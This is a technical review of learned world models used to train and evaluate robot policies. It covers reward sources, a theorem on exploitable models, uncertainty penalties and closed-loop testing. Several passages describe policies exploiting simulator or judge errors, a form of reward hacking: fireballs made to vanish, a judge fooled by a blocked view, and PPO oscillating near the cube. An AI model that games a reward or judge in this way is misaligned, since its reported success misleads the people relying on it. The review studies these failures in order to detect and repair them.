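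In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt the ANYmal model and confirmed that it helps to train the model on its own predictions. In all ten held-out recordings, the model trained this way had a smaller error after 368 steps than one trained on single steps, although the latter was more accurate one step ahead.

However, more accurate models did not reliably produce policies that could walk. Singh trained policies in various models and tested the policies in a physics engine. The Zurich group's released model produced a policy that walked. Singh then trained 18 copies of that model a little further on data from the physics engine. All 18 predicted the engine's behaviour better than the original, both one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed.

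None of the models Singh trained from scratch produced a walking policy. Those trained on the Zurich recordings used only about 8,000 steps of data, 0.13% as much as the original, so their failure is less surprising. The tests used no real robot, and the physics engine's description of ANYmal was Singh's own. Even so, an engineer shouldn't assume that a more accurate model will train a better policy.

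### Practice for vision-language-action models

Recap improved a vision-language-action model through hundreds of attempts on real robots, and people had to reset and label each attempt. A video world model can replace some of those attempts. The policy receives an image and an instruction and proposes a short sequence of actions, called a chunk. The video model generates a video of the result, and the policy continues from the last generated frame.

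*World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts with an OpenVLA policy that had learned from demonstrations on a small robot arm. Its video model has 609 million parameters and learned from a large collection of recordings from many robots. For each starting image, the policy produces eight rollouts of up to 40 steps. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, looks at the frames and gives each rollout a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

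The method calculates each rollout's advantage without a critic. It takes the rollout's reward, subtracts the average for its group of eight, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so each success gets an advantage of +1.62 and each failure gets −0.54. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the program discards the group.

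The table gives success rates on the real arm, from five sets of ten trials. The third column is a control in which the policy imitated its own successful rollouts from the video model. The fourth gives results after practice in SIMPLER, a copy of the robot's surroundings built in a physics engine.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitating successful rollouts | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in the video model |
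|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close a drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put an eggplant in a sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put an eggplant in a basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The average success rate over the four tasks rose from 28.5% to 67.5%. The control used the same number of predicted steps but gained almost nothing. Apparently the policy needed to learn which of its actions led to failure, as well as see successful rollouts.

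The comparison with SIMPLER is harder to interpret. SIMPLER offered fewer tasks to practise, and the policy succeeded so rarely there that Sharma and colleagues had to give partial rewards for steps such as grasping. On the other hand, they built simulated copies of the four test tasks in SIMPLER, while the training set for the video model did not include those tasks.

Training took one to two days on four NVIDIA H200 processors. The researchers also tried having the policy practise from a single image of the test scene. This raised its success rate for closing the drawer from 62% to 100%, but the policy generally got worse at other tasks.

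*RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used harder tasks and much shorter rollouts. A two-armed robot had to sort bricks from a moving conveyor belt, pack and zip a backpack, and close a cardboard box. The policy was π0.5, and each task had 2,300 to 3,100 demonstrations and at least 500 recorded attempts by the policy, according to the paper's appendix.

From a recorded starting point, RISE predicts the result of at most two chunks, each lasting less than two seconds, and never simulates a whole task. A value model estimates from the images how close the robot is to success. The advantage of a chunk is the average estimate over the predicted frames minus the estimate at the start. For example, if the value model rates the start at 0.40 and the three predicted frames at 0.42, 0.46 and 0.50, the advantage is 0.46 − 0.40 = +0.06.

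The policy then learns to produce each chunk with the chunk's advantage as an input. On the real robot, the program always enters the highest advantage, much as Recap always enters "positive". The video model and the value model do not run on the robot, so they add no delay.

| Task | Demonstrations only | With human corrections | Recap | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort bricks | 35% | 15% | 50% | 85% |
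| Pack a backpack | 30% | 50% | 40% | 85% |
| Close a box | 35% | 40% | 60% | 95% |

Each result comes from 20 trials, so 85% means 17 successes and 50% means 10. The gap on any one task is uncertain, but RISE had the best result on all three. Recap may have been at a disadvantage, because Yang and colleagues had no access to the policy it was designed for and used π0.5 instead. They gave Recap 50,000 extra training steps, but its success rate stayed between 30% and 50%.

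In tests on brick sorting, the policy succeeded 35% of the time without any practice in the model, 40% with its new actions but not the predicted scenes, and 70% with both. Most of the gain apparently came from practising in situations that the recordings didn't contain.

Training still required real data. In another test, the success rate was highest when 60% of the training examples were real, and it fell to 5% when only 10% were real.

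RISE also shows how practice in a model replaces robot time with computing time. Training the video model took seven days on 16 H100 processors, adapting it to the tasks took three days on eight, and training the value model took another day on eight. The total was 144 processor-days before the policy started to practise. Yang and colleagues also chose their video model for its speed. It generates 25 frames from three cameras in under two seconds, while they report that Cosmos takes more than ten minutes.

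### Where the reward comes from

In a physics engine, a program can check whether the mug is within 1 cm of the mark. In a learned simulator, the reward usually has to come from another network:

| Source of the reward | Example | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula applied to predicted measurements | Robotic World Model | A model that predicts the relevant measurements | Predicted measurements may be wrong |
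| Reward predictor | The Dreamer agents | Recordings with logged rewards | Covers only the tasks in the log |
| General vision-language model | World-Gymnast | A written instruction | May misjudge what the video shows |
| Value model | RISE | Successes and failures on the same task | New training for new tasks |

Even the first option can depend on a learned judgement. Singh points out that Robotic World Model predicts falls with a separate network trained only on real states. During practice, a robot counts as fallen only if this network predicts a fall from simulated states, which it was never trained on.

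RISE's value model learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. Its simplest training target is the fraction of a demonstration that has passed, so a frame halfway through should score 0.5. A model trained only on this target can give steadily rising scores even when the gripper has missed the object. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second target, which works backwards from +1 at the end of a successful attempt and −1 at the end of a failed one. Without it, the success rate in the brick-sorting tests fell from 70% to 35%.

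A poor judge does more than add noise, because the policy learns to produce whatever the judge mistakes for success. Suppose one way of pushing the mug succeeds 60% of the time and leaves the mark in view, so the judge accepts only 5% of the failures. Another way succeeds 20% of the time but leaves the arm in front of the mark, and the judge accepts 80% of those failures. The judge's success rates are then:

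Clear view: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 62%

Blocked view: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%

Training would favour the second way of pushing, even though it is a third as likely to succeed, and more training would only make the policy better at blocking the view.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, found similar problems when they used rewards to train video models rather than robot policies. They tried two general scoring systems for generated video. One gave 0.79 out of 1 to a video whose physical errors were hidden from view, and 0.80 to one with an artificially simplified background. The other gave 3 out of 5 for physics to a video that broke physical laws. The scores barely rose during training, and the videos hardly improved.

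The replacement reward system first describes what happens in the video without being given the task, so that the task is less likely to bias the description. It separately lists what the task requires, then compares the two. Task completion makes up 70% of the score, physical plausibility 20% and image quality 10%. By itself, this formula would give 0.3 to a flawless video in which the robot achieves nothing. The system therefore sets the reward to zero whenever the task has clearly failed or the video doesn't show enough to tell.

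The researchers report better results for three video models. They developed the system on the same 180 videos they used to assess its judgements, so its accuracy on new videos is less certain. World-Gymnast's judge, by contrast, receives the instruction and every third frame, so it could miss a brief collision between those frames. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's mistakes can lead to poor training.

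### Practise in advance or plan at run time

Whether to train a policy inside the model or use the model to plan each action depends partly on how often the robot will repeat the task. Suppose planning takes 16 seconds per action on one processor, as it did with V-JEPA 2-AC, and each attempt needs 18 actions. World-Gymnast trained its policy for one to two days on four processors, which would be enough time to plan about 1,200 to 2,400 attempts. A warehouse robot could exceed that number in a week, but a robot that gets a different job every hour might never repeat one task that often. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the world model, which both approaches require.

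Speed is often the reason to train a policy instead of searching for actions while the robot runs. A walking robot that needs 50 commands a second has only 20 milliseconds for each, which is too short for a long search. The policy from Robotic World Model takes about a millisecond per step.

A planner is easier to change than a trained policy. It can use a new goal photograph immediately, and if engineers correct the model's prediction for hard pushes, the next plan uses the correction. A trained policy keeps the behavior it learned from the old model until engineers retrain it. The policy also has more opportunity to learn the model's errors, because training rewards the same mistake over many rollouts, whereas a planner gets a new camera image after each action. Some methods reduce this risk by lowering the reward when the model's prediction is uncertain.

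Training a policy in advance seems better when a robot will perform a fixed set of tasks thousands of times, provided engineers can check the policy on real hardware. Planning is more practical when goals change often. A robot can also combine the two, as in TD-MPC2, where the policy proposes plans and the planner improves them.

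## Finding and repairing the errors a policy exploits

Training favours actions that the model scores highly, including those whose results it predicts too optimistically. Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018, when they trained controllers inside a learned version of a game in which the player dodges fireballs.

The controller earned a point for every time step it survived. In early experiments it learned to move in a way that, in some rollouts, stopped the monsters from firing at all. If a fireball did start to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which no movement does in the real game. The predictor calculated the next frame from its memory. The controller received this memory as input, so training could find movements that steered the memory away from fireballs.

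Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the learned game more random. Their predictor outputs a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how widely the program samples from it. At a high temperature, unlikely outcomes happen more often, so a trick that depends on the predictor's exact response becomes unreliable. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in the real game:

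| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, out of a maximum of 2,100, so the two controllers with the best scores in the learned game did no better than random in the real one. At a temperature of 0.10, though, the controller didn't need a trick to score well, because the predictor never switched to the outcome in which a monster fires. Almost any behaviour earned the maximum, so the controller had nothing to learn.

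At a temperature of 1.30, randomness made the learned game so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results varied less between attempts. Finding the best temperature required tests in the real game, which were inexpensive for a video game but would be expensive for a robot.

### A reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it predicts a higher expected return for policy A than for policy B when B actually has the higher return.

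The operator's mug recordings produce such a model. Suppose a push earns 1 if nothing spills. The model fitted to the recordings predicts an average of 1.00 for hard pushes and 0.90 for gentle ones, but the true averages are 0.60 and 0.95. A robot using this model would choose hard pushes because the model ranks the two in the wrong order. A model that predicted 0.40 and 0.75 would be wrong by 0.20 for both, but a robot using it would still correctly choose gentle pushes.

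The paper proves that a reversed pair almost always exists. There must be one unless the model and reality rank all the policies identically, or either the model or reality gives every policy the same return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states, all of them reachable, at least two actions, discounted rewards, and the same reward function in the model and in reality. It also assumes that policies assign probabilities to actions, and that the set of policies includes every small adjustment to at least one of its members.

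The theorem is not circular, because two different rankings could differ only in their ties, without reversing any pair. The theorem rules out this case, in which a model gives equal returns to two policies whose real returns differ but never ranks the worse of any two policies higher.

The proof compares what happens to the two returns when a policy changes slightly. Suppose a policy consists of two numbers, the probability of pushing hard on a dry bench and the probability of pushing hard on a wet one:

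| Change to the policy | Change in the model's return | Change in the real return |
|---|---|---|
| Dry bench: +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Wet bench: +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Dry bench: +0.01, wet bench: −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |

Raising either probability alone improves both the model's return and the real return, so the model looks trustworthy. But raising one and lowering the other improves the model's return and reduces the real return, so the policies before and after this change are a reversed pair.

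The rates of change form a gradient, which is (2, 1) in the model and (1, 2) in reality. Whenever the two gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. This can be avoided only if the gradients point the same way for every policy in the region. Because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, a pattern that holds throughout one small region extends to all policies. The proof uses this to show that if the gradients align throughout the region, the two rankings are identical everywhere.

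Considering only good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best one. But the paper's title is a little too strong, since an imperfect model can still rank every policy correctly. For example, a model might predict that a mug will tip left when it actually tips right. If the attempt ends without reward either way, the error doesn't change the ranking. A network trained on camera images is unlikely to make only harmless errors like this one. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will find a reversed pair, or that the reversal will be large.

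Reward hacking is also a reversal, but it happens because the reward function fails to express what the designer wants. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved a similar theorem about reward hacking in 2022. Their proof relies on the return being proportional to the reward, but the return has no such simple relation to the probabilities in a world model. The new proof covers both problems.

The paper also shows that constructing a suitable second reward can turn any case of model exploitation into a case of reward hacking. The converse is false, because if the reward depends only on the action and every policy ignores the state when choosing actions, a wrong reward can reverse a ranking of policies but a wrong world model cannot.

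### How far ahead is safe

Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out when large ones are impossible. Let e be the largest reversal that the engineer will tolerate. A reversal exceeds e if the model prefers one policy by more than e and reality prefers the other by more than e. Let d be the model's worst error: the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the predicted and true probability of any set of next states. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, the safe horizon is:

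H = ( (1 + e) + √( (1 − e)² + 4e/d ) ) / 2

No reversal can exceed e if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most H, where γ is the discount factor. For example, a γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten steps.

For e = 1, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√d. An error of d = 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps, and d = 0.0001 gives 101. Looking about ten times as far ahead requires an error a hundred times smaller. DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps, which would require a worst error of about 0.000009.

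An example with two grips shows that the formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose a robot earns 1 for every step it holds a mug, with an effective horizon of 11 steps. Grip A never slips, and grip B slips with a probability of 1% per step. The model has these two probabilities swapped, so d = 0.01. In reality, A returns 11 and B returns 10. The model predicts 10 for A and 11 for B, so each prediction is off by exactly 1.

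A tolerance of 1 is meaningless for a task that gives a single reward of 1 for success, because no two returns can differ by more than 1. With e = 0.1 and an effective horizon of 20 steps, d must be at most 0.00026. To show that one kind of push tips the mug with a probability below 0.00026, a robot would need to make about 11,500 such pushes in a row without a tip. That would test only one action in one state, while d is the worst error over all states and actions.

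Continuous positions cause another difficulty. If a model puts all its probability on a point 1 mm from where the mug actually stops, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so d = 1 and the safe horizon is only 1 + e, even though the prediction is accurate enough for most purposes. The theorem covers only finite sets of states.

The worst error, d, is also a poor guide to the actual danger. In one of the paper's small examples, with an effective horizon of ten steps, d was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, compared with a guaranteed limit of 8.79. In another, d was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35, compared with a limit of 8.52. The formula explains why long horizons need very accurate models, but it would be hard to use to certify a robot's model.

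### Signs of an exploit

The clearest warning that a policy is exploiting a world model's errors is predicted success that keeps rising while actual success doesn't. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) plotted both while they trained a vision-language-action model inside a video world model. They measured actual success in a physics simulator rather than on a real robot, so they could test often. Before they retrained the world model, success inside it could keep improving while success in the simulator lagged behind.

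A robotics team can test at intervals instead. If the model predicts 90% success and the robot succeeds in only five of ten attempts, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true success rate were 90%, a result that poor would occur only about twice in a thousand such tests. But the error could be in the network that judges success rather than in the predicted motion, so someone also has to watch the rollouts.

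The rollouts with the highest rewards are the most useful to watch. Objects that jump, vanish or move without being touched are strong evidence of an exploit. A sharp picture doesn't mean the prediction is accurate. In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people label 50 predicted clips, of which 18 contained hallucinations, meaning predictions that don't match what really happens. When a clip with a hallucination was paired with one without, a standard measure of image quality scored the hallucinated clip as worse only 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

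Another check is to start the same policy from different points in the task. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot that packs a phone into a box in four stages. When rollouts started at the beginning of the task, the model increasingly overestimated how often the robot would complete the later stages. Its estimates were closer to the real results when each rollout started from images recorded at the beginning of a stage. In one long rollout, objects drifted and disappeared.

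An engineer can also run the policy in a second model trained from different random starting values. An exploit that depends on an error specific to one network will probably fail there. But two models trained on the same recordings can share an error, so a policy that scores well in both may still be exploiting one.

### The box that jumped into the hand

Once engineers have found an exploit, they can use it to decide which data to collect. Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) did this with a Unitree G1 humanoid in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*. The robot had to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. Its policies learned from scratch inside a world model, without imitating demonstrations.

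In one rollout, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box slid towards it. The researchers repaired the model as follows:

1. They trained a policy in the model until it earned high rewards by exploiting an error.
2. They ran that policy on the real robot and recorded what actually happened.
3. They took the model they had trained on the original 16.5 hours of play data and trained it further on those data and all the new recordings. They also trained a new network to predict the reward.
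4. They trained another policy in the repaired model and repeated the process.

They did this seven times, adding between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of recordings each time and 4.4 hours in total. In the examples they show, the repaired model no longer makes the box jump or slide.

This method collects data where the policy's behaviour depends on a wrong prediction, so it wastes less robot time than undirected play. But engineers have to run the policy on a real humanoid knowing that it relies on an error. In this case, the policy could turn each joint by only about 1 degree per step, at ten steps a second.

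The researchers also looked for errors by hand. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the simulated robot and explored the model's predictions. The team then recorded more data in situations the model predicted badly. They used this approach for the humanoid and a four-legged robot.

#### Two models for one policy

Training a policy with gradients saves rollouts, but calculating them through a large video model is expensive. For a single 16-step rollout, it took 1.5 seconds and 45.6 GB of memory. Amigo and colleagues therefore used a large diffusion model to predict the future and a small recurrent state-space model to calculate the gradients:

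1. The policy chooses an action, and the large model generates the next camera image.
2. The small model's encoder turns this image into a latent state, from which the policy chooses its next action.
3. After 16 steps, the program uses the small model to estimate how a slight change to each action would have affected the return, and adjusts the policy accordingly.

The small model only has to predict one step ahead, because it gets a new image from the large model at every step. It also keeps training on the large model's images, so it stays accurate for the actions the policy currently prefers. With this method, the same gradient calculation takes 0.059 seconds and 3.6 GB of memory. The method doesn't prevent exploitation, because any error in the large model's images still affects the policy.

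The researchers tested the method on three real robots, with ten attempts per task:

| | Push a T-shaped block into place | Push a cube into a goal | Grasp and lift a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Flexiv arm | Four-legged Unitree Go2 | Unitree G1 humanoid |
| Large model | 4 million parameters | 1.0 billion parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Robot data | 4 hours | 12 hours | 20.9 hours |
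| Two-model method | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Imitation | Not tested | 6 | 7 |
| PPO in the large model | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Small model alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage over imitation is convincing only for the cube. The imitation policy never got the cube all the way into the goal, so the researchers counted an attempt as a success if the cube came close. On the box task, eight successes against seven is no real difference. The imitation policy also needed much less data, 231 demonstrations or about 43 minutes of recording. But play data can be used for other tasks, and the two-model policy for the cube had learned to turn around and look for the cube when it was out of view.

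PPO, which scores sampled actions, did badly in the same large model. With short training episodes on the cube task, it learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly, because frames that resembled the task earned a reward of 1 even if the cube never reached the goal. This is closer to reward hacking than to model exploitation, because real cubes and robots can move like that and the fault was in the reward. Amigo and colleagues also tried SAC and IQL, but compared them only inside the world model, where both earned less reward than the two-model method.

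The results don't show how much the repairs helped. The researchers didn't report how often the humanoid succeeded with a policy from the unrepaired model, or what another 4.4 hours of ordinary play would have achieved.

### Does the new policy's data help more?

Jiang and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in simulation. They trained a video model on 1,500 attempts by the original policy, improved the policy inside it, then collected 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and trained the model further. They then continued training the policy in the updated model. As a control, they trained another model on 2,500 attempts by the original policy.

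| Attempts used to train the world model | Average success on two groups of simulated tasks |
|---|---|
| 1,500 by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

More data from the original policy added 1.7 percentage points, while the same amount from the improved policy added 6.7. This supports the idea behind the humanoid repairs, although the researchers just ran the improved policy and did not select attempts that exploited an error.

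WoVR also tries to keep long rollouts stable. The model's input always includes the first camera image, which helps keep the background and objects from drifting. During training, WoVR adds slight noise to the other input images so that the model learns to cope with the imperfect frames it generates.

WoVR raised the average success rate over three tasks from 51% to 80% on a real Franka arm, and from 16% to 29% on a less precise AgileX Piper arm. WMPO, an earlier method that trains policies in a video model without these measures, reached 65% on the Franka and 19% on the Piper. Each figure comes from 90 attempts, so WoVR's advantage on the Franka arm is fairly clear. Most Piper attempts still failed, because a more reliable learned simulator can't compensate for everything else that goes wrong on a robot.

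### Shorter rollouts

A policy has less opportunity to exploit a model if each rollout is short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) based an algorithm called MBPO on this idea in *When to Trust Your Model*. MBPO picks a state from the real recordings, runs the current policy in the model for a few steps, and stores the result. The policy then learns from a mixture of real and predicted steps. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style overview, there are often 5 to 20 predicted steps for each real one once the model is good enough.

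Janner and colleagues first derived a guarantee that a policy trained with MBPO would keep improving, but it was so conservative that, under it, real data was always preferable to the model's predictions. The analysis justified using predictions only when they included a measured estimate of how well the model generalised.

Short rollouts can miss delayed consequences. If a hard push makes the mug tip four steps later, a three-step rollout won't show it, and the policy has to rely on the critic's estimate of what comes next. Short rollouts also stay close to the recorded states, so the policy learns little about states that only a better policy would reach. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) therefore varies the rollout length depending on where the model appears reliable.

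WoVR starts some rollouts from images recorded shortly before the point where the original policy usually fails. The policy can then practise the difficult moment without the world model first having to predict a long lead-up. Removing this step lowered average success in the simulated comparison only modestly, from 82.5% to 79.7%.

For the phone-packing task, Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to all four stages. The whole task takes about 700 steps, but each rollout covers one stage, starts from recorded images, and earns a reward if the robot completes that stage. They tested each policy on the whole task with the real robot, 20 times:

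| How the policy practised | Success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% |
| Whole task, one reward at the end | 50% |
| Whole task, a reward for each stage | 55% |
| Single stages, mostly the early ones | 20% |
| Single stages, all equally often | 75% |

The fourth row shows that short rollouts can make a policy worse. In that version, the program chose stages in proportion to how often whole-task rollouts reached them, so the policy had less practice at the last stage, closing the lid. It completed that stage in 4 of the 18 attempts that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 when the program chose all stages equally often.

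Shorter rollouts also reduced the time for each policy update from 121 minutes to 28. But someone has to divide the task into stages, mark them in the recordings and train a judge for each one.

Zhou and colleagues found that the way policies explore also causes errors. Training adds random noise to the actions, and if every action in a chunk gets different noise, the simulated arm jitters, which makes the model's predictions worse. They therefore added the same noise to every action in a chunk. After 50 updates, the policy succeeded in 93% of attempts at one simulated task, compared with 77% with independent noise. On another task, the figures were 92% and 89%.

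### Penalties for doubtful predictions

A program can lower the reward wherever the model may be wrong, instead of shortening rollouts. MOPO and MOReL, two methods from 2020, do this for policies that learn only from recorded data. Both train several predictors, but they measure uncertainty differently.

MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward:

penalized reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

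Each predictor also estimates the standard deviation of its own prediction, and MOPO uses the largest of these estimates as the uncertainty. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Suppose the uncertainty about the mug's slide is 2 cm for a hard push and 0.05 cm for a gentle one, and the model predicts a reward of 0.9 for the hard push and 0.7 for the gentle one. With λ = 0.2 per centimetre, the penalized rewards are 0.50 and 0.69, so the policy learns to push gently.

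MOReL ends a rollout in an artificial state with a low reward if the predictors disagree by more than a set amount. Both methods reverse Plan2Explore's principle that a robot gathering data should seek uncertain predictions, because a policy that must work without further data should avoid them.

In 2025, Li, Krause and Hutter extended their Robotic World Model to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions over long rollouts, and they penalized the policy during training for relying on uncertain predictions. They report that this lets policies trained only on recorded data work on real robots.

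The penalty may make the policy avoid a good action just because the recordings contain few examples of it, but too small a penalty lets the policy keep exploiting the model's errors. Finding the right value of λ may take trials on the real robot.

Uncertainty estimates can also be too low. Amigo and colleagues had their humanoid models predict the same recordings eight times and compared the spread of the predictions with their error. The ratio of spread to error should be near 1 for a well-calibrated model, but it was 0.67 for the large model and 0.28 for the small one. The small model was often wrong in the same way each time, so a penalty based on its spread would have missed much of the error.

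Chen and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise bad predictions. It receives eight predicted frames, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout, and outputs a hallucination score from 0 to 1. To create training examples, they predicted the outcomes of recorded actions and compared the predictions with the real video. The target score combined errors in image features, depth and motion with a measure of image quality. In the test with 50 labelled clips, the network scored the hallucinated clip higher than the clip without hallucinations in 94% of pairs.

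During policy training, the program reduces the reward R according to the score H:

adjusted reward = (1 − α × H) × R

With α = 0.3, a successful rollout with a score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.97, and one with a score of 0.8 gets 0.76. This small gap can still strongly influence the policy, which learns from differences within a group of eight rollouts. If all eight succeed, four with each score, dividing each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of +0.94 and −0.94, the same as in a group with four successes and four failures.

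The formula corrects only false successes. If the model wrongly predicts that a good push will fail, the reward is 0 with or without the adjustment.

In simulation, the score raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on another, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. With α = 1, success on the third group was 66.2%, so the best penalty depends on the task. On a real G1 humanoid, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for WoVR without its retraining step and 27 for demonstrations alone. Three more successes than WoVR are too few to show that the score helps on real robots.

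Neither type of penalty would correct the model trained on the operator's mug recordings. The predictors would all make the same confident error about hard pushes, and a hallucination detector trained on the same recordings would accept a video of a clean hard push, because every hard push in them was clean.

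## Testing a policy in the model, and what the result proves

A policy that pushes every mug hard spills 40% of them in reality, but a test in the model fitted to the operator's mug recordings would find no spills. Developers still want to test policies in learned simulators because real tests are slow. Comparing five policies on four tasks from 20 starting positions takes 400 attempts on a real robot, and someone has to reset the scene after each one.

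### The procedure

An engineer who wants to know which of several policies pushes the mug best could proceed like this:

1. Choose the policies and decide in advance what counts as success, such as an upright mug within 1 cm of the mark after at most 40 steps.
2. Set up 20 or so starting scenes on the bench and photograph each one with the robot's own cameras.
3. Run every policy in the model, closed loop, starting from each photograph.
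4. Have people or a vision-language model judge whether each rollout succeeded.
5. Recreate each scene on the bench, run the same policies on the real robot, and judge the results by the same rule.
6. Compare the two sets of results.

If they agree, the engineer can test further policies in the model alone, as long as those policies resemble the ones compared. Wu and colleagues warn that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the model's errors. For a minimal test on real hardware, Yu and colleagues recommend three to five policies of clearly different strength. A full test would add policies that behave differently from those that produced the training data, and policies trained in the model.

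Many policies also need the arm's joint angles, which a video model doesn't generate. *PiL-World* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a video model for closed-loop tests and assumes that the joints reach the positions commanded by the last action. This is reasonable while the arm moves freely. But when a real gripper presses against a jammed object, the joints lag behind the command, and the joint angles given to a policy in the simulator don't show that lag.

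The judge can also miss events in a rollout. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) introduced an early system of this kind, later named WorldGym, in which a vision-language model decides whether the robot succeeded. Sharma and colleagues tested their own policies in WorldGym, taking the majority of five verdicts per rollout. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), WorldGym's released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40, so all five verdicts could miss a collision at frame 10.

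*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* also ran three policies on 17 WorldGym tasks in five different world models. Because each model generates different images, a policy may choose different actions in each, even when it starts from the same photograph. The paper took the real success rates for each task from an earlier publication. This saves a lot of robot time, but without matched trials, the comparison can't show whether a model predicted success on the same attempts that succeeded in reality.

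### Why a good picture is a weak guide

Replaying recorded actions open loop and measuring how closely the predicted frames match the real ones is a much easier way to judge a model, but it leaves out the policy's reactions. In a closed-loop test, if the model draws the mug 1 cm too far to the left, the policy pushes towards the wrong place, and the model then has to predict the result of a push that nobody recorded.

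Ma and colleagues measured both kinds of error for PiL-World and an earlier model, Ctrl-World. The image error in the table is LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, averaged over 15 frames predicted from recorded actions. The success gap is the difference between the success rate in the model and the success rate on the real robot.

| Task | Image error, Ctrl-World | Image error, PiL-World | Success gap, Ctrl-World | Success gap, PiL-World |
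|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort cubes | 0.145 | 0.097 | 72 points | 15 points |
| Stack bowls | 0.137 | 0.110 | 73 points | 4 points |
| Stack blocks | 0.128 | 0.121 | 45 points | 17 points |

On the block task, the two models' images were almost equally accurate, but the policy's simulated success rate was much further from the real one in Ctrl-World. The policy succeeded in 5% of Ctrl-World's rollouts and 50% of real attempts, even though Ctrl-World's image error was lower on this task than on any other.

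Three people also marked the first frame in which each rollout went obviously wrong, for example because an object vanished. If this happens at frame 30 of 75, the rollout's hallucination-free ratio is 40%. PiL-World averaged 84% for bowls and 43% for blocks, even though its image error was only 10% higher for blocks. A block placed a few millimetres off centre looks almost right, but it can bring down the tower later in the rollout.

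Yu and colleagues cite the WorldArena benchmark, which found that ranking models by image quality gave a different order from ranking them by usefulness. They also cite RoboWM-Bench, which found that video quality did not reliably predict whether a robot could carry out the actions shown.

### Testing whether the model follows commands

A model that ignores commands may still predict a plausible average success rate if the tested policies resemble those in its training data. It therefore makes sense to check how the model responds to commands before running any policies in it.

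The most direct check is to run two different commands from the same starting position and compare how far apart they leave the mug in reality and in the model. Yu and colleagues call this an action-effect measure. The distance alone isn't enough, because if pushes to the left and right leave the real mug 4 cm apart, a model that swaps left and right would also give 4 cm. They also propose comparing each prediction with the recording of the same action.

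Varying one part of the command in small steps also helps. If pushes of 2, 3 and 4 cm slide the real mug 1, 2 and 3 cm, the predicted distances should increase in the same way.

A round-trip test needs no new recordings. The engineer commands the arm to move out and back through empty space, and the last predicted image should match the first. However, a model in which nothing ever moves would also pass, so the engineer has to check that the arm moved in the images between.

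Evaluations should measure a world model's errors in predicting the robot arm separately from its errors in predicting objects. Quevedo and colleagues used image-recognition software to outline the arm and the objects in each frame, then calculated the pixel error within each outline. Their model reproduced arm movements well, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate.

*Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* argues that even with many failures in the training data, current world models capture the effects of actions poorly because they treat the action as a side input. The paper's system, dWorldEval, instead converts images, instructions and actions into the same kind of token and processes them together in one network.

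For tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues suggest example thresholds. A model should order the effects of different actions correctly at least 70% of the time and rank pairs of policies correctly at least 75% of the time. Its predicted success rates should be within 15 percentage points of the real ones on average. These requirements are modest, since guessing would rank half the pairs correctly.

### A perfect ranking with the wrong success rates

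Suppose an engineer tests five policies on the real robot and in the model:

| Policy | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the real robot | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Success in the model | 55% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 85% |
| Overstatement, in points | 35 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

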